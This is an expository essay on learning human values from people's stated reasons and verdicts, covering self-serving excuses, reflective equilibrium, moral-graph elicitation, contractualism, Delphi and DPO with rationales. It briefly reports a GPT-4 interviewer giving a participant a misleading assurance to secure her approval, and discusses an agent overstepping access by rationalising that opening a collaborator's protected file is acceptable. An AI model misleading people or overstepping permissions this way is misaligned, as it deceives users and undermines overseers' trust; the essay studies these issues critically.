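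In another version, the player sees that one option pays her $6 and the other $5, but not what the stranger gets. The stranger's payments may be the same as before, or swapped, so that the $6 option is also better for the stranger. The player can find out for free by clicking a button. If she cares about the stranger, she should click. Many people didn't click and took the $6. People were less generous in this version than when they could see both payments from the start.

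The original comparison used data from only 35 people, but it has replicated well. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 213 people and found a similar effect size. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, so people weren't just trying to look good to the experimenter. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. The option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

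Some of that 40% may have been incurious or in a hurry. But the meta-analysis found evidence that people also avoid information so that they can be selfish and still think well of themselves.

A player who didn't click can truthfully explain that she took the $6 because she didn't know it would hurt anybody. A learner could wrongly infer from this that she would have chosen the equal split if she had known. To avoid this mistake, it should treat her decision not to click as a choice too, using the recipe from Jeon and colleagues. She could have found out for free and chose not to, which is evidence about how much she cares. A learner that receives only her final choice and her explanation won't have that evidence.

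Sharing a decision can also make people more selfish. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which Alice and Bob both choose, and a third person, Cindy, gets the bad payment only if both are selfish. Each is then much more likely to choose selfishly, even though both know how the payments work. Each may hope that the other will be generous.

### Why self-serving reasons do more harm than noise

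Random mistakes tend to cancel out as a learner collects more data, but self-serving ones add up. Let C be the hypothesis that Dana really believes employees may mislead a manager who sets impossible deadlines, and suppose that the learner starts with even odds. Over several months she gives five reasons that support C, each about a different missed deadline. The learner treats each reason as twice as likely if C is true, so

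$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{five reasons})}{P(\text{not } C \mid \text{five reasons})} = 1 \times 2^5 = 32$$

This makes the probability of C 32/33, or about 97%. But if Dana always gives whatever reason suits her, she would have given the same five reasons whether or not C was true. Her reasons are then no evidence about C, so its probability should still be 50%.

Suppose instead that she tossed a coin each time to decide whether to give a reason for C or against it. These reasons would be just as worthless, but they would all point the same way only one time in 16. Most often they would split three to two, leaving the learner 67% confident in one side or the other.

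Noisy reasons that contain some truth are better still, because the majority becomes more reliable as more are collected, as with noisy verdicts. Convenient reasons make a learner more confident without making it more accurate, and ten of them would raise its confidence to 99.9%.

The learner would do better to consider what Dana stands to gain. Suppose she gives a convenient reason 95% of the time if C is true and 80% of the time if it is false. One convenient reason should raise the probability of C only from 50% to 54%. If she gives an inconvenient reason, such as that her manager was relying on her, the probability should fall to 20%, because she is four times as likely to give such a reason if C is false. So a reason that goes against the speaker's interests can be much more informative than one that supports them.

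For this calculation, the learner must know which reasons are convenient for the speaker. That is easy when a motorcyclist wants more money, but much harder when Dana has a grudge she hasn't mentioned to anyone.

Asking more people helps if their interests differ. In Stark and Milyavsky's study, the motorcyclist's lawyers put a fair settlement at about $55,500 on average, and the driver's lawyers at about $39,100. A learner that averaged equal numbers of estimates from each side would arrive at about $47,300, which at least favours neither. If it had estimates only from the motorcyclist's lawyers, adding a thousand more of those lawyers would only increase its confidence in $55,500.

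On many moral questions, one side is missing from the data. If a learner asks only Dana's colleagues about lying to managers, it will hear only from people who have deadlines themselves and may want to excuse the lie. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when their peers share it, so the colleagues may also reinforce each other's excuses. Interviewers can correct this by also talking to managers, but when a question affects future generations or animals, they can't interview those affected.

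### Asking people who don't know their place

If knowing their own position biases people, researchers could ask for their judgments before they learn it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their future position in it. The students who judged the Texas lawsuit before learning their side were in a simple version of this situation.

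Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested the idea on moral dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 people. They first asked some participants what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, then asked everyone the ordinary moral question. Participants who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall, including when they made a real donation to charity and when they answered a policy question about self-driving cars.

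Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, also recorded people's reasons. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to have the assistant prioritize the worst-off. They also more often explained their choice in terms of fairness, without prompting, and were more likely to stand by it after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change their minds.

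A person who doesn't know what would benefit her can't choose a reason because it benefits her, which is encouraging for a learner that uses reasons as well as verdicts. Her reason could still be post hoc, but it should not be biased in her favour. If she stands by her choice even when it turns out to disadvantage her, the learner has better evidence that she meant it.

But people behind the veil moved towards different principles in the two sets of experiments, and these principles can conflict. In the dilemmas Huang and colleagues used, people could often maximise their own chance of survival by saving the larger group, and the veil moved them towards the greatest total good. Weidinger and colleagues asked how to share out help among people who started with more or less, and there the veil moved participants towards helping the worst-off. So the veil can remove a source of bias, but the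 answers still depend on what the researchers ask.

Dana also can't easily reason from behind a veil of ignorance now. A researcher can ask her to imagine that she might be the manager, but she knows that she isn't, and she knows what she has already told him. A learner would do better to ask her about impossible deadlines before she misses one.

### Arguing the other side

Negotiators can also try to see the dispute from the other side. Babcock and colleagues asked half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. In that half, the gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award was $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other half, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. The researchers had earlier told people about the bias, but this made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were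 immune themselves.

Stark and Milyavsky found that law students who listed the weaknesses in their client's case no longer predicted awards that favoured their own side. But the gap between what the two sides considered fair barely narrowed, from $16,351 to $15,684. The students apparently became better at predicting how a judge would see the case without changing their minds about what was right. A value learner is meant to learn what people think is right, so it shouldn't assume that someone who can list the objections to her view has corrected for them.

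A learner could go further and reverse the roles by asking Dana about a junior colleague who misleads *her* because she set an impossible deadline. The experiment with Chip and Tyrone suggests that it shouldn't ask this right after she has excused her own lie, because she may excuse the colleague too to stay consistent. It could ask on another day, or before Dana's own lie comes up.

Another method is to test the same reason when the speaker has nothing to gain from it. Ahumada and colleagues repeated an experiment by Christine Exley on people who decline to give to charity because the donation might not do any good. Participants put a value on a gamble that might pay out to a charity. In some choices the alternative was a certain donation to the same charity, and in others it was certain money for themselves. If the risk itself bothered them, it should have bothered them equally in both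 kinds of choice.

In Exley's original study, people valued a charity gamble 9.8 percentage points lower when the alternative was money for themselves. In the replication, the drop was 4.7 points. Some people evidently used the risk as an excuse not to give. A learner that recorded only their refusals would have inferred that they were unusually cautious about charity.

Ahumada and colleagues also tested whether people who make one kind of excuse tend to make others. They compared the excuse about risk, the refusal to click for information, and a third excuse in which people persuade themselves that the other player is selfish and so deserves less. They found no substantial link among the three. A learner therefore can't measure a person's self-deception once and discount all her reasons by the same amount.

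### Comparing words with costly choices

People can say that fairness matters without giving anything up, so a learner might rely more on what they sacrifice for it. Somebody who could keep $6 of $10 but splits it equally gives up a dollar to be fair. If Dana admits to her manager that she missed the deadline and loses a bonus because of it, her admission is better evidence that she values honesty than anything she could say about honesty.

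But the experiments on choosing not to know show that costly choices can mislead too. Some people who would pay a dollar to be fair when they can see how their choice affects the stranger stop paying when they can avoid finding out. They may have been paying to avoid feeling selfish rather than to help the stranger. A stronger test is to give people an excuse and see who doesn't use it. A player who clicks the button, learns that taking $6 would hurt the stranger and then takes $5 has turned down an easy excuse to keep the extra dollar.

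A selfish choice is also weak evidence that someone doesn't hold the principle it violates. People fail to live up to values they sincerely hold, and Dana may lie to her manager and be ashamed of it. If a learner always inferred her values from her actions rather than her words, it would mistake every lapse for an expression of her values.

### Partiality that people can defend

These remedies all assume that a learner should remove the influence of self-interest, but people generally don't think they ought to be impartial about everything. Most would think less of a father who let his daughter drown to save two strangers. A learner that discounted every reason favouring the speaker or her family would discard obligations that are central to many people's lives. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model treats the weight a person gives to herself and her family as part of her moral theory, and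 doesn't correct for it.

The surveys on self-driving cars show how hard it is to tell the difference. People found the sacrifice less moral when they imagined a family member in the car than when they imagined riding alone. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), the data show that people who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths. If so, part of what looks like selfishness may be a wish to protect other people in the car, which many parents would call a duty.

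Bonnefon and colleagues describe the results as a social dilemma in which everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's sacrifices without making one. But they asked which car was *more moral*, and an act can be admirable without being required. Someone could consistently praise a stranger who gives away a kidney, be glad such people exist, keep both of her own, and oppose a law that would take one. In another of the surveys, people rated self-sacrifice as highly moral but on average didn't want the law to enforce it, as we would expect if they held this kind of view. A learner that concluded they were hypocrites would be making a normative assumption about how much morality demands.

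One way to separate defensible partiality from mere convenience is to ask whether the speaker would allow it to everyone. A mother who thinks all parents may put their own children first has a principle, even though it benefits her, while one who thinks only she may do so probably doesn't. On Scanlon's view, the question would be whether anyone, including the strangers who lose out, could reasonably reject the permission.

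Dana's excuse should therefore cover Tom if he too had an impossible deadline when he lied about his report. If she still condemns him, the learner has good reason to doubt that her new principle is her real reason for excusing herself. Even if she excuses him, the principle could still be convenient, because a rule that lets employees mislead managers suits them both, so the learner would need to ask the manager as well.

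## Building a target from interviews and reflection

Dana's views about lying are inconsistent. She condemns Tom's lie about the report, shrugs off the same lie from a friend, and excuses her own. Yet she insists that coworkers must be able to rely on each other's word. An AI system can't act on all of these views at once, so its builders need a way to turn her verdicts and reasons into something it can follow.

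Rawls described the best-known procedure for reconciling moral verdicts with principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her verdicts on particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and works out what those principles imply about other cases. If a principle clashes with a verdict, she gives up whichever she finds less convincing, then checks everything again. She is in reflective equilibrium when nothing clashes. She can revise anything along the way, so neither her verdicts nor her principles are the foundation.

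### Dana tries to make her views fit

Rawls uses only considered judgments, which excludes verdicts people give hesitantly, while upset, or when they stand to gain. Dana should therefore set aside the verdict on her own lie. She should set aside her verdict on Tom too, but she doesn't realise she resents him, so she keeps it.

Dana's principle about people who work together explains what was wrong with Tom's lie to the manager, but not why he was wrong to tell a stranger on a train that he was a marine biologist. She is sure that the second lie was wrong too, so she widens the principle to cover everyone. The wider principle implies that a colleague was wrong to lie to get somebody to a surprise party. Dana can't believe that, so she adds an exception for lies that the deceived person will be glad about. The principle also implies that her friend's lie and her own were wrong. By now she trusts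 it more than her feelings about either lie, so she accepts that both were wrong, and her judgments now agree with her principle.

Suppose Dana had started in the week she missed her deadline, when she was surest that employees may mislead a manager who sets impossible deadlines. Rawls's filter should exclude this judgment, but Dana has to apply the filter herself, and she doesn't think she is making excuses. Her principle applies to her friend and, once she learns that Tom's deadline was impossible too, to Tom. So she drops her verdict on him, and her judgments are consistent again. She reaches the opposite conclusion about Tom because she started out sure of different things. This can happen to careful thinkers too, since the order in which philosophers read a set of cases affected which principles they endorsed.

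She could also find a principle that lets her keep every verdict, such as that friends have earned some leniency and people who push past their colleagues haven't. This explains why she condemns Tom and excuses her friend, but it only turns her grudge into a principle. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a verdict backed only by conviction is no better than a fiction, and that making fictions consistent doesn't make them true. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a similar point about reasoning. Many gamblers bet as if a run of heads makes tails more likely, and would accept that principle on reflection, so their bets and their principle are in equilibrium even though both are wrong.

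Defenders such as Norman Daniels reply that people should also consider rival principles and any relevant facts, including psychological ones. If somebody reminds Dana that Tom got the promotion she wanted, she may reconsider. This wider version seems clearly better, but it helps Dana only if she accepts that the promotion influenced her, and it doesn't guarantee that two people who complete it will agree.

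### From an interview to a value card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure for a whole population. Each participant describes one value and then judges whether some values improve on others in particular situations, without having to make all of her views consistent.

They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes, so only that counts as a value. By this definition, "abortion is murder" isn't a value either, though a value may have led someone to say it.

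In the trial, participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants. If a participant offered a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protected, when she had lived by it, or whom she admired for living by it. These questions were meant to reveal what she pays attention to when she makes a choice.

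The chatbot turned the answers into a value card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. These lists can distinguish values that share a name. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a short talk about the method, describes three people who all value honesty but get different cards. One attends to whether a statement feels right in her body, another to whether listeners might take her words more strongly than she intended, and the third to whether her methods support the claim.

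Dana's card might list "chances to warn people before they make plans based on what I told them". This is more useful to an AI system than "honesty", because it suggests what to do for a user who is behind on a report. The chatbot also asks about her own choices rather than Tom's, and her choices have less to do with her grudge.

But the card relies on Dana to report what she attends to. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people would find it hard to describe a pattern of attention they had never practised, which makes values harder to fake than slogans. That seems plausible when people are faking deliberately, but less so when they are sincerely mistaken. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings would probably have said they attended to the fabric. The trial didn't compare anyone's card with their behaviour, so a card is better evidence of a principle Dana endorses than of what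 drives her choices.

One published interview shows how much the chatbot can shape the result. A participant said that abortion was murder, then recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that ChatGPT shouldn't encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and she accepted it, repeating that it should apply only to fellow Christians. She seems to have approved the card because of this assurance, which was misleading because the cards were collected to build a target for a model that serves everybody.

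### Which value is wiser?

The next step is to compare cards. The paper defines one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other all along, or balance it against something else that matters.

People find it hard to judge in the abstract whether one value is wiser than another, so GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moved from one value to the other. In one story, the narrator relied on discipline and felt exhausted, then discovered through a chat about astronomy that curiosity made the work easy. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, an arrow was added from the less wise value to the wiser one, labelled with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

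GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. A story could just as easily describe someone who followed her curiosity from hobby to hobby, finished nothing, and was grateful to discover discipline. If people approved of that story too, the direction of the arrow would depend on which story they read. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using real stories from users instead.

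To find the wisest values, they use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. Suppose that three cards, "Protecting my friends", "Staying out of trouble" and "Following the rules", each have an arrow to "Keeping my word", which has a single arrow to "Warning people early". With PageRank's usual settings, the scores in this invented graph are:

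| Card | Arrows leading to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three cards | 0 | 0.09 |
| Keeping my word | 3 | 0.34 |
| Warning people early | 1 | 0.38 |

"Warning people early" wins with one arrow because it improves on a value that improves on three others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. This method can find a value that few people would have thought of. But the winner depends on a single comparison, so one slanted story could change the result.

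### What the trial found

The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of them arrived at a card. After the researchers merged cards that expressed the same value, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the next. A cycle suggests a conflict that no wiser value resolves, and researchers using the method can only ignore those arrows, hold a vote, or train separate models.

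Some evidence suggested that the ranking favors the values of people with relevant experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The result is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

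About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. The paper also reports an 89% figure for fairness, but describes it in two ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. According to an appendix, 89% of people whose value ranked lower endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix's claim is much stronger, because someone can accept a ranking as fair and still think it is wrong.

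These ratings are good evidence that people across the political spectrum didn't feel cheated, which matters if the public is to accept the result. People who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else. The process also scored higher than two exercises on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, though this may be partly because people enjoyed a long conversation with an attentive chatbot, regardless of the result.

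The ratings can't establish that the cards are accurate, because people who miss a swap in a choice-blindness experiment also approve of what they see. A better test would be to give some participants a stranger's card and count how many say it expresses what they care about. The trial accidentally did something similar by showing participants an existing card when their new one closely resembled it, and 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well. Either the matching was very good or people accept most sensible cards. Participants also judged cards written for the other two questions to be wise for their own question 38.3% of the time, about as often as cards written for that question (38.2%). The values may transfer well to new situations, or the cards may be too agreeable for participants to tell apart.

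Nobody in the trial talked to a model trained on the graph. The woman who called abortion murder may like a card about faith but object to the advice a model gives the girl. The winning value in her part of the graph was about a person's relationship with their own faith and conscience, which leaves out her claim that abortion is murder. If that claim is true, abortion isn't a matter for each person's conscience, so the process may have avoided the disagreement rather than resolved it.

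### From a graph to institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), whose core contributors include the inventors of the moral graph, extends the idea from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. It argues that values get lost as they pass from users to companies and investors. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. An AI system can then do exactly what its company wants and still serve its users badly.

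Their remedy is "thick models of value", which build in some view of what a value is and how values relate. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. The moral graph is one example. It would let an AI system record that someone became wiser, whereas a list of preferences would show only that she changed. The proposed uses include AI representatives that negotiate with fast-moving companies on the public's behalf, and intermediaries that pay a firm according to how much its customers' lives improve.

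A grammar of values that counts patterns of attention but not slogans rests on a normative assumption. *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges this and argues that every method of learning preferences makes such assumptions too, because someone has to choose which questions to ask. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the proposal's own assumptions are the right ones. The proposal also describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, and leaves open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system.

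### Agreeing on verdicts but not on principles

Klingefjord and colleagues think that people who disagree about an answer often agree about the underlying values. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the reverse. They selected 500 short moral cases from the public ETHICS dataset, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 88% of the time on average.

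People who judged an everyday action wrong also picked the principles behind their verdict from a list of ten, which included avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The overlap between two people's picks averaged 0.42, but only 0.27 in cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty.

The 88% and the 0.42 measure different things. For verdicts, two people either match or don't, and with two options they would match about half the time by chance. For principles, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of principles that both people picked by the number that either picked:

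$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If Dana picks truthfulness and promise-keeping, and a colleague picks truthfulness and harm, they share one of the three principles they picked between them. Their overlap is therefore 0.33, even though they agree on something important. Two people who each picked two of the ten principles at random would have an average overlap of about 0.14. An overlap of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that people agreed 42% of the time.

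Two sets of questions in the study allow a fairer comparison between reasons and verdicts, because people had to pick a single reason and the researchers measured agreement the same way. People matched 63% of the time on what was right or wrong with an excuse, and 73% of the time on the reason in cases about justice. These questions had more options than the verdicts, so people would match less often by chance. In the justice cases, they chose "deserved" 52% of the time and "not deserved" 37%, so they would match by chance about 41% of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, verdicts score 0.76 and justice reasons about 0.53. This comparison is rough because the verdict figure covers all five kinds of case, but people seem to have agreed less on reasons.

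That doesn't refute Klingefjord and colleagues, who deliberately chose divisive questions, whereas many of the ETHICS cases have fairly clear answers. The tasks also differed, since the annotators each had to name the principles that mattered, while participants in the American trial mostly judged values that other people had named. When those participants had to describe their own values, they also varied a lot, producing 85 in total. People may well name different reasons and still accept each other's, as Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning would suggest. Researchers could test this by showing the annotators one another's principles and asking whether those were good reasons too.

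If Dana's colleagues all condemn Tom but cite different principles, they could still disagree about the marine biologist. A learner that had recorded only their verdicts on Tom wouldn't predict that disagreement.

### Models that agree for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues gave the same cases to seven language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the human annotators on 88% to 89% of verdicts, and four smaller open models did so on 79% to 86%. The reasons matched less well:

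| What they chose | Measure | Two people | Two of the three leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday cases | Overlap | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duty cases | Overlap | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Reason for judging an excuse | Share matching | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason in justice cases | Share matching | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The models resembled each other more than people resembled each other. But a person's principles overlapped only slightly less with a model's than with another person's, so the low figures in the last column mostly reflect how much people vary.

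People and models differed most clearly in the kind of reason they gave. In one case, somebody won't pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the duty cases, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, and harm and respect more.

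Agreement on verdicts didn't predict agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini scored almost the same on verdicts, but Claude's mix of reasons was considerably closer to people's. These results don't show how the models reached their verdicts, since a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful too. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so people from elsewhere might have chosen different principles.

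The finding raises a concern about using a language model to conduct the interviews and write the stories. If GPT-4 had the same bias towards respect and away from promises, it could have changed Dana's card from "I keep my word" to "I treat colleagues with respect", and she might have approved the new wording.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a target that requires much less knowledge of Dana's mind. They argue that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, this means living up to the ideal of a good assistant.

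On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what somebody wants or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. It helps her think through hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her values, which may outweigh her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and may refuse to harm them.

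They argue, in part, that changing preferences make a poor target. If Dana's preferences changed only because she learned more, an assistant could aim at what she would want once informed. But if they change because she takes up a new way of life or adapts to bad circumstances, her later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than her earlier ones. Something other than her preferences has to determine how the assistant should treat the change.

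They also think developers already train models to fit a role, whatever they call it. Annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it suits their own lives. If Dana asks for help telling her manager that an unfinished report is finished, a system that matches her preferences would write the lie. A good assistant would probably offer to draft a request for more time, and it could do so without determining whether she condemned Tom out of principle or resentment.

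Somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does, and Dana and her manager may disagree about that for self-serving reasons. Adding up their preferences might not settle the disagreement fairly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that doesn't show the model should do it, and it may be right to give the copyright holders a veto. Meeting the standards of a role also isn't enough if the role itself is bad, as it is for a loan shark's debt collector.

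### What people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, develop the idea of agreement further. In their version of contractualism, the right arrangement is one that everyone affected would accept, without deception or coercion, because it leaves each of them better off. They suggest measuring this with a formula from bargaining theory:

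$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how much person *i* gains from arrangement *x* compared with no agreement. Because the formula multiplies the gains instead of adding them, it favours sharing. If two people gain 4 each, the product is 16. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the total is higher but the product is only 9.

Nobody can negotiate over every decision, so an AI system would approximate a negotiation. It could consult real people, simulate what they would say, imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that earlier agreements produced. It should choose the method with the best expected result after accounting for the time and effort the method takes. Most of the time, it can follow a rule such as "don't tell your manager that unfinished work is finished," which takes little effort. A surprise party is unusual enough to justify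 simulating the negotiation, and the person deceived would presumably agree to the lie.

To test this, the researchers wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable collaborator's protected file without permission. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Four language models did badly on these hard cases when prompted to reason from rules. They got nearly everything right when prompted to simulate a negotiation, but wrote much longer responses. When they were prompted to choose a method to suit the case, their accuracy and response length fell in between.

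The researchers wrote the answer key using the contractualist ideal, so an answer counts as right when it applies their theory correctly. The experiment doesn't test whether the people affected would have agreed, and a simulated negotiation can be self-serving. An agent whose goal is to finish its task has an incentive to conclude that the collaborator wouldn't mind, much as Dana might conclude that her manager would understand. The formula also depends on what each person would have without an agreement, so someone who starts with very little may get a poor deal and still count as better off.

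As on Scanlon's view, Dana's stated reason can serve as a justification without being faithful. But the system still has to estimate what she, Tom and the manager would each gain, so it has to learn what they care about.

### Reasoning that grows with capacity

All these proposals start from human judgments or interests as people now understand them. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, warn that an AI system that imitates human judgments may also copy the limits of human thinking. They describe two such limits. Breadth is how many people, groups and relationships someone takes into account, and depth is how far she follows the consequences. With a fixed budget *B* for thinking, breadth *b* and depth *h* have to satisfy something like

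$$c_1 b + c_2 b h^p \le B$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *p* are constants, with *p* at least 1. If *p* is 1 and the budget is large, considering twice as many people and relationships roughly halves how far ahead someone can look.

Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the two extremists alone or the connector too. Over the first two steps, sanctioning all three looks better (−0.09 against −0.30, where higher is better), because it stops extreme views from spreading. In the long run it is worse (−0.96 against −0.63), because the connector's resentment reaches everyone. The long-run difference of about 0.32 is the moral regret of thinking only two steps ahead. A moderator who treated the connector and the extremists as one group would make the same mistake however far ahead she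 looked, since she couldn't sanction them separately.

On this view, people who share the same values can still disagree because they use their limited thinking differently. Dana may condemn Tom after considering only the manager, while a colleague who considers the whole team may excuse him. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that an AI system should reason more broadly and deeply as its capacity grows, rather than learn to reproduce either verdict.

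But they calculate regret from a formula for how good each outcome is, and they assume the formula is already known. A value learner has to find this formula, and until it does, it can't tell whether Dana overlooked the team or decided that the team mattered less than the truth. More computing power would help only after something else, perhaps her own explanation, had settled which was true.

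## Training models on reasons as well as verdicts

Developers can treat Dana's remark about relying on each other's word as evidence of what she values. Or, if they have already decided that their model should be honest, they can put the remark in its training data to teach it why honesty matters. For teaching, it doesn't matter whether trust influenced Dana's verdict on Tom, or whether the remark came from her, a novelist or another model.

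Most experiments on training with reasons test whether explanations help a model learn values that somebody has chosen, so a positive result doesn't show that people's explanations are good evidence of what those people value.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Delphi, first released in 2021, shows how well a model can predict people's moral verdicts without being trained on their reasons. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn late at night. The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans. Given a new situation, Delphi returns a short verdict such as "it's rude". It matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for general-purpose models from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

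Delphi's judgements also depended on context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It had learned something that works like a principle about when people may kill animals, although nobody had given it one. Jiang and colleagues see this as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements and look for the principles behind them.

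But Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make, especially on odd questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It also denied 1.3% of statements that a particular group has a particular human right, most often when the group was poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. Perhaps Delphi had partly learned how the world treats poor people, which wasn't what the researchers were asking about.

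To correct such mistakes, the researchers built a hybrid version that breaks a situation into parts. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts, adds verdicts from ten moral rules such as "do not kill", and chooses the overall judgement with the fewest contradictions. The rules came from a philosopher's theory of common morality. Nobody asked the people who supplied the 1.7 million verdicts for their reasons, so even this version used principles to correct what Delphi had learned, not to find out what those people valued.

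### Adding reasons to preference data

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a reason to each verdict in the kind of data that developers use for RLHF. They built on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on verdicts without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it than an untrained copy, the reference model, would be:

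$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the scale. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Just and colleagues added a second term for the reason *s*, so that training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,A) - \hat r(x,B)\big) - \gamma \log \pi(s \mid x, A \succ B)$$

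The first term is small when the model favours A, the answer that won the comparison. The second is small when the model is likely to write the reason *s* when asked why A is better than B. The number γ sets how much the reasons count. The model therefore has to learn both to agree with each verdict and to explain it.

On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to train a model whose answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time. When the comparisons included reasons, 3,000 were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. Head to head, the models trained with reasons beat the ordinary DPO models more than 60% of the time. Their answers were also shorter, by a factor of more than five on that dataset, and slightly more accurate on trivia questions.

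These were small models by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the contests. More importantly for value learning, language models wrote the reasons. In the main experiments, Just and colleagues asked the same model they were about to train why one answer was better. It had no access to whatever had produced the original preference, so its reasons were guesses, like those of the students who predicted how a passage from a novel would affect them.

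The guesses still helped, probably because they pointed to features that matter in many comparisons. The model learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity and conciseness, than from detailed ones about a particular answer. This is useful for training a model cheaply, but it doesn't show whether Dana picked an answer for its clarity.

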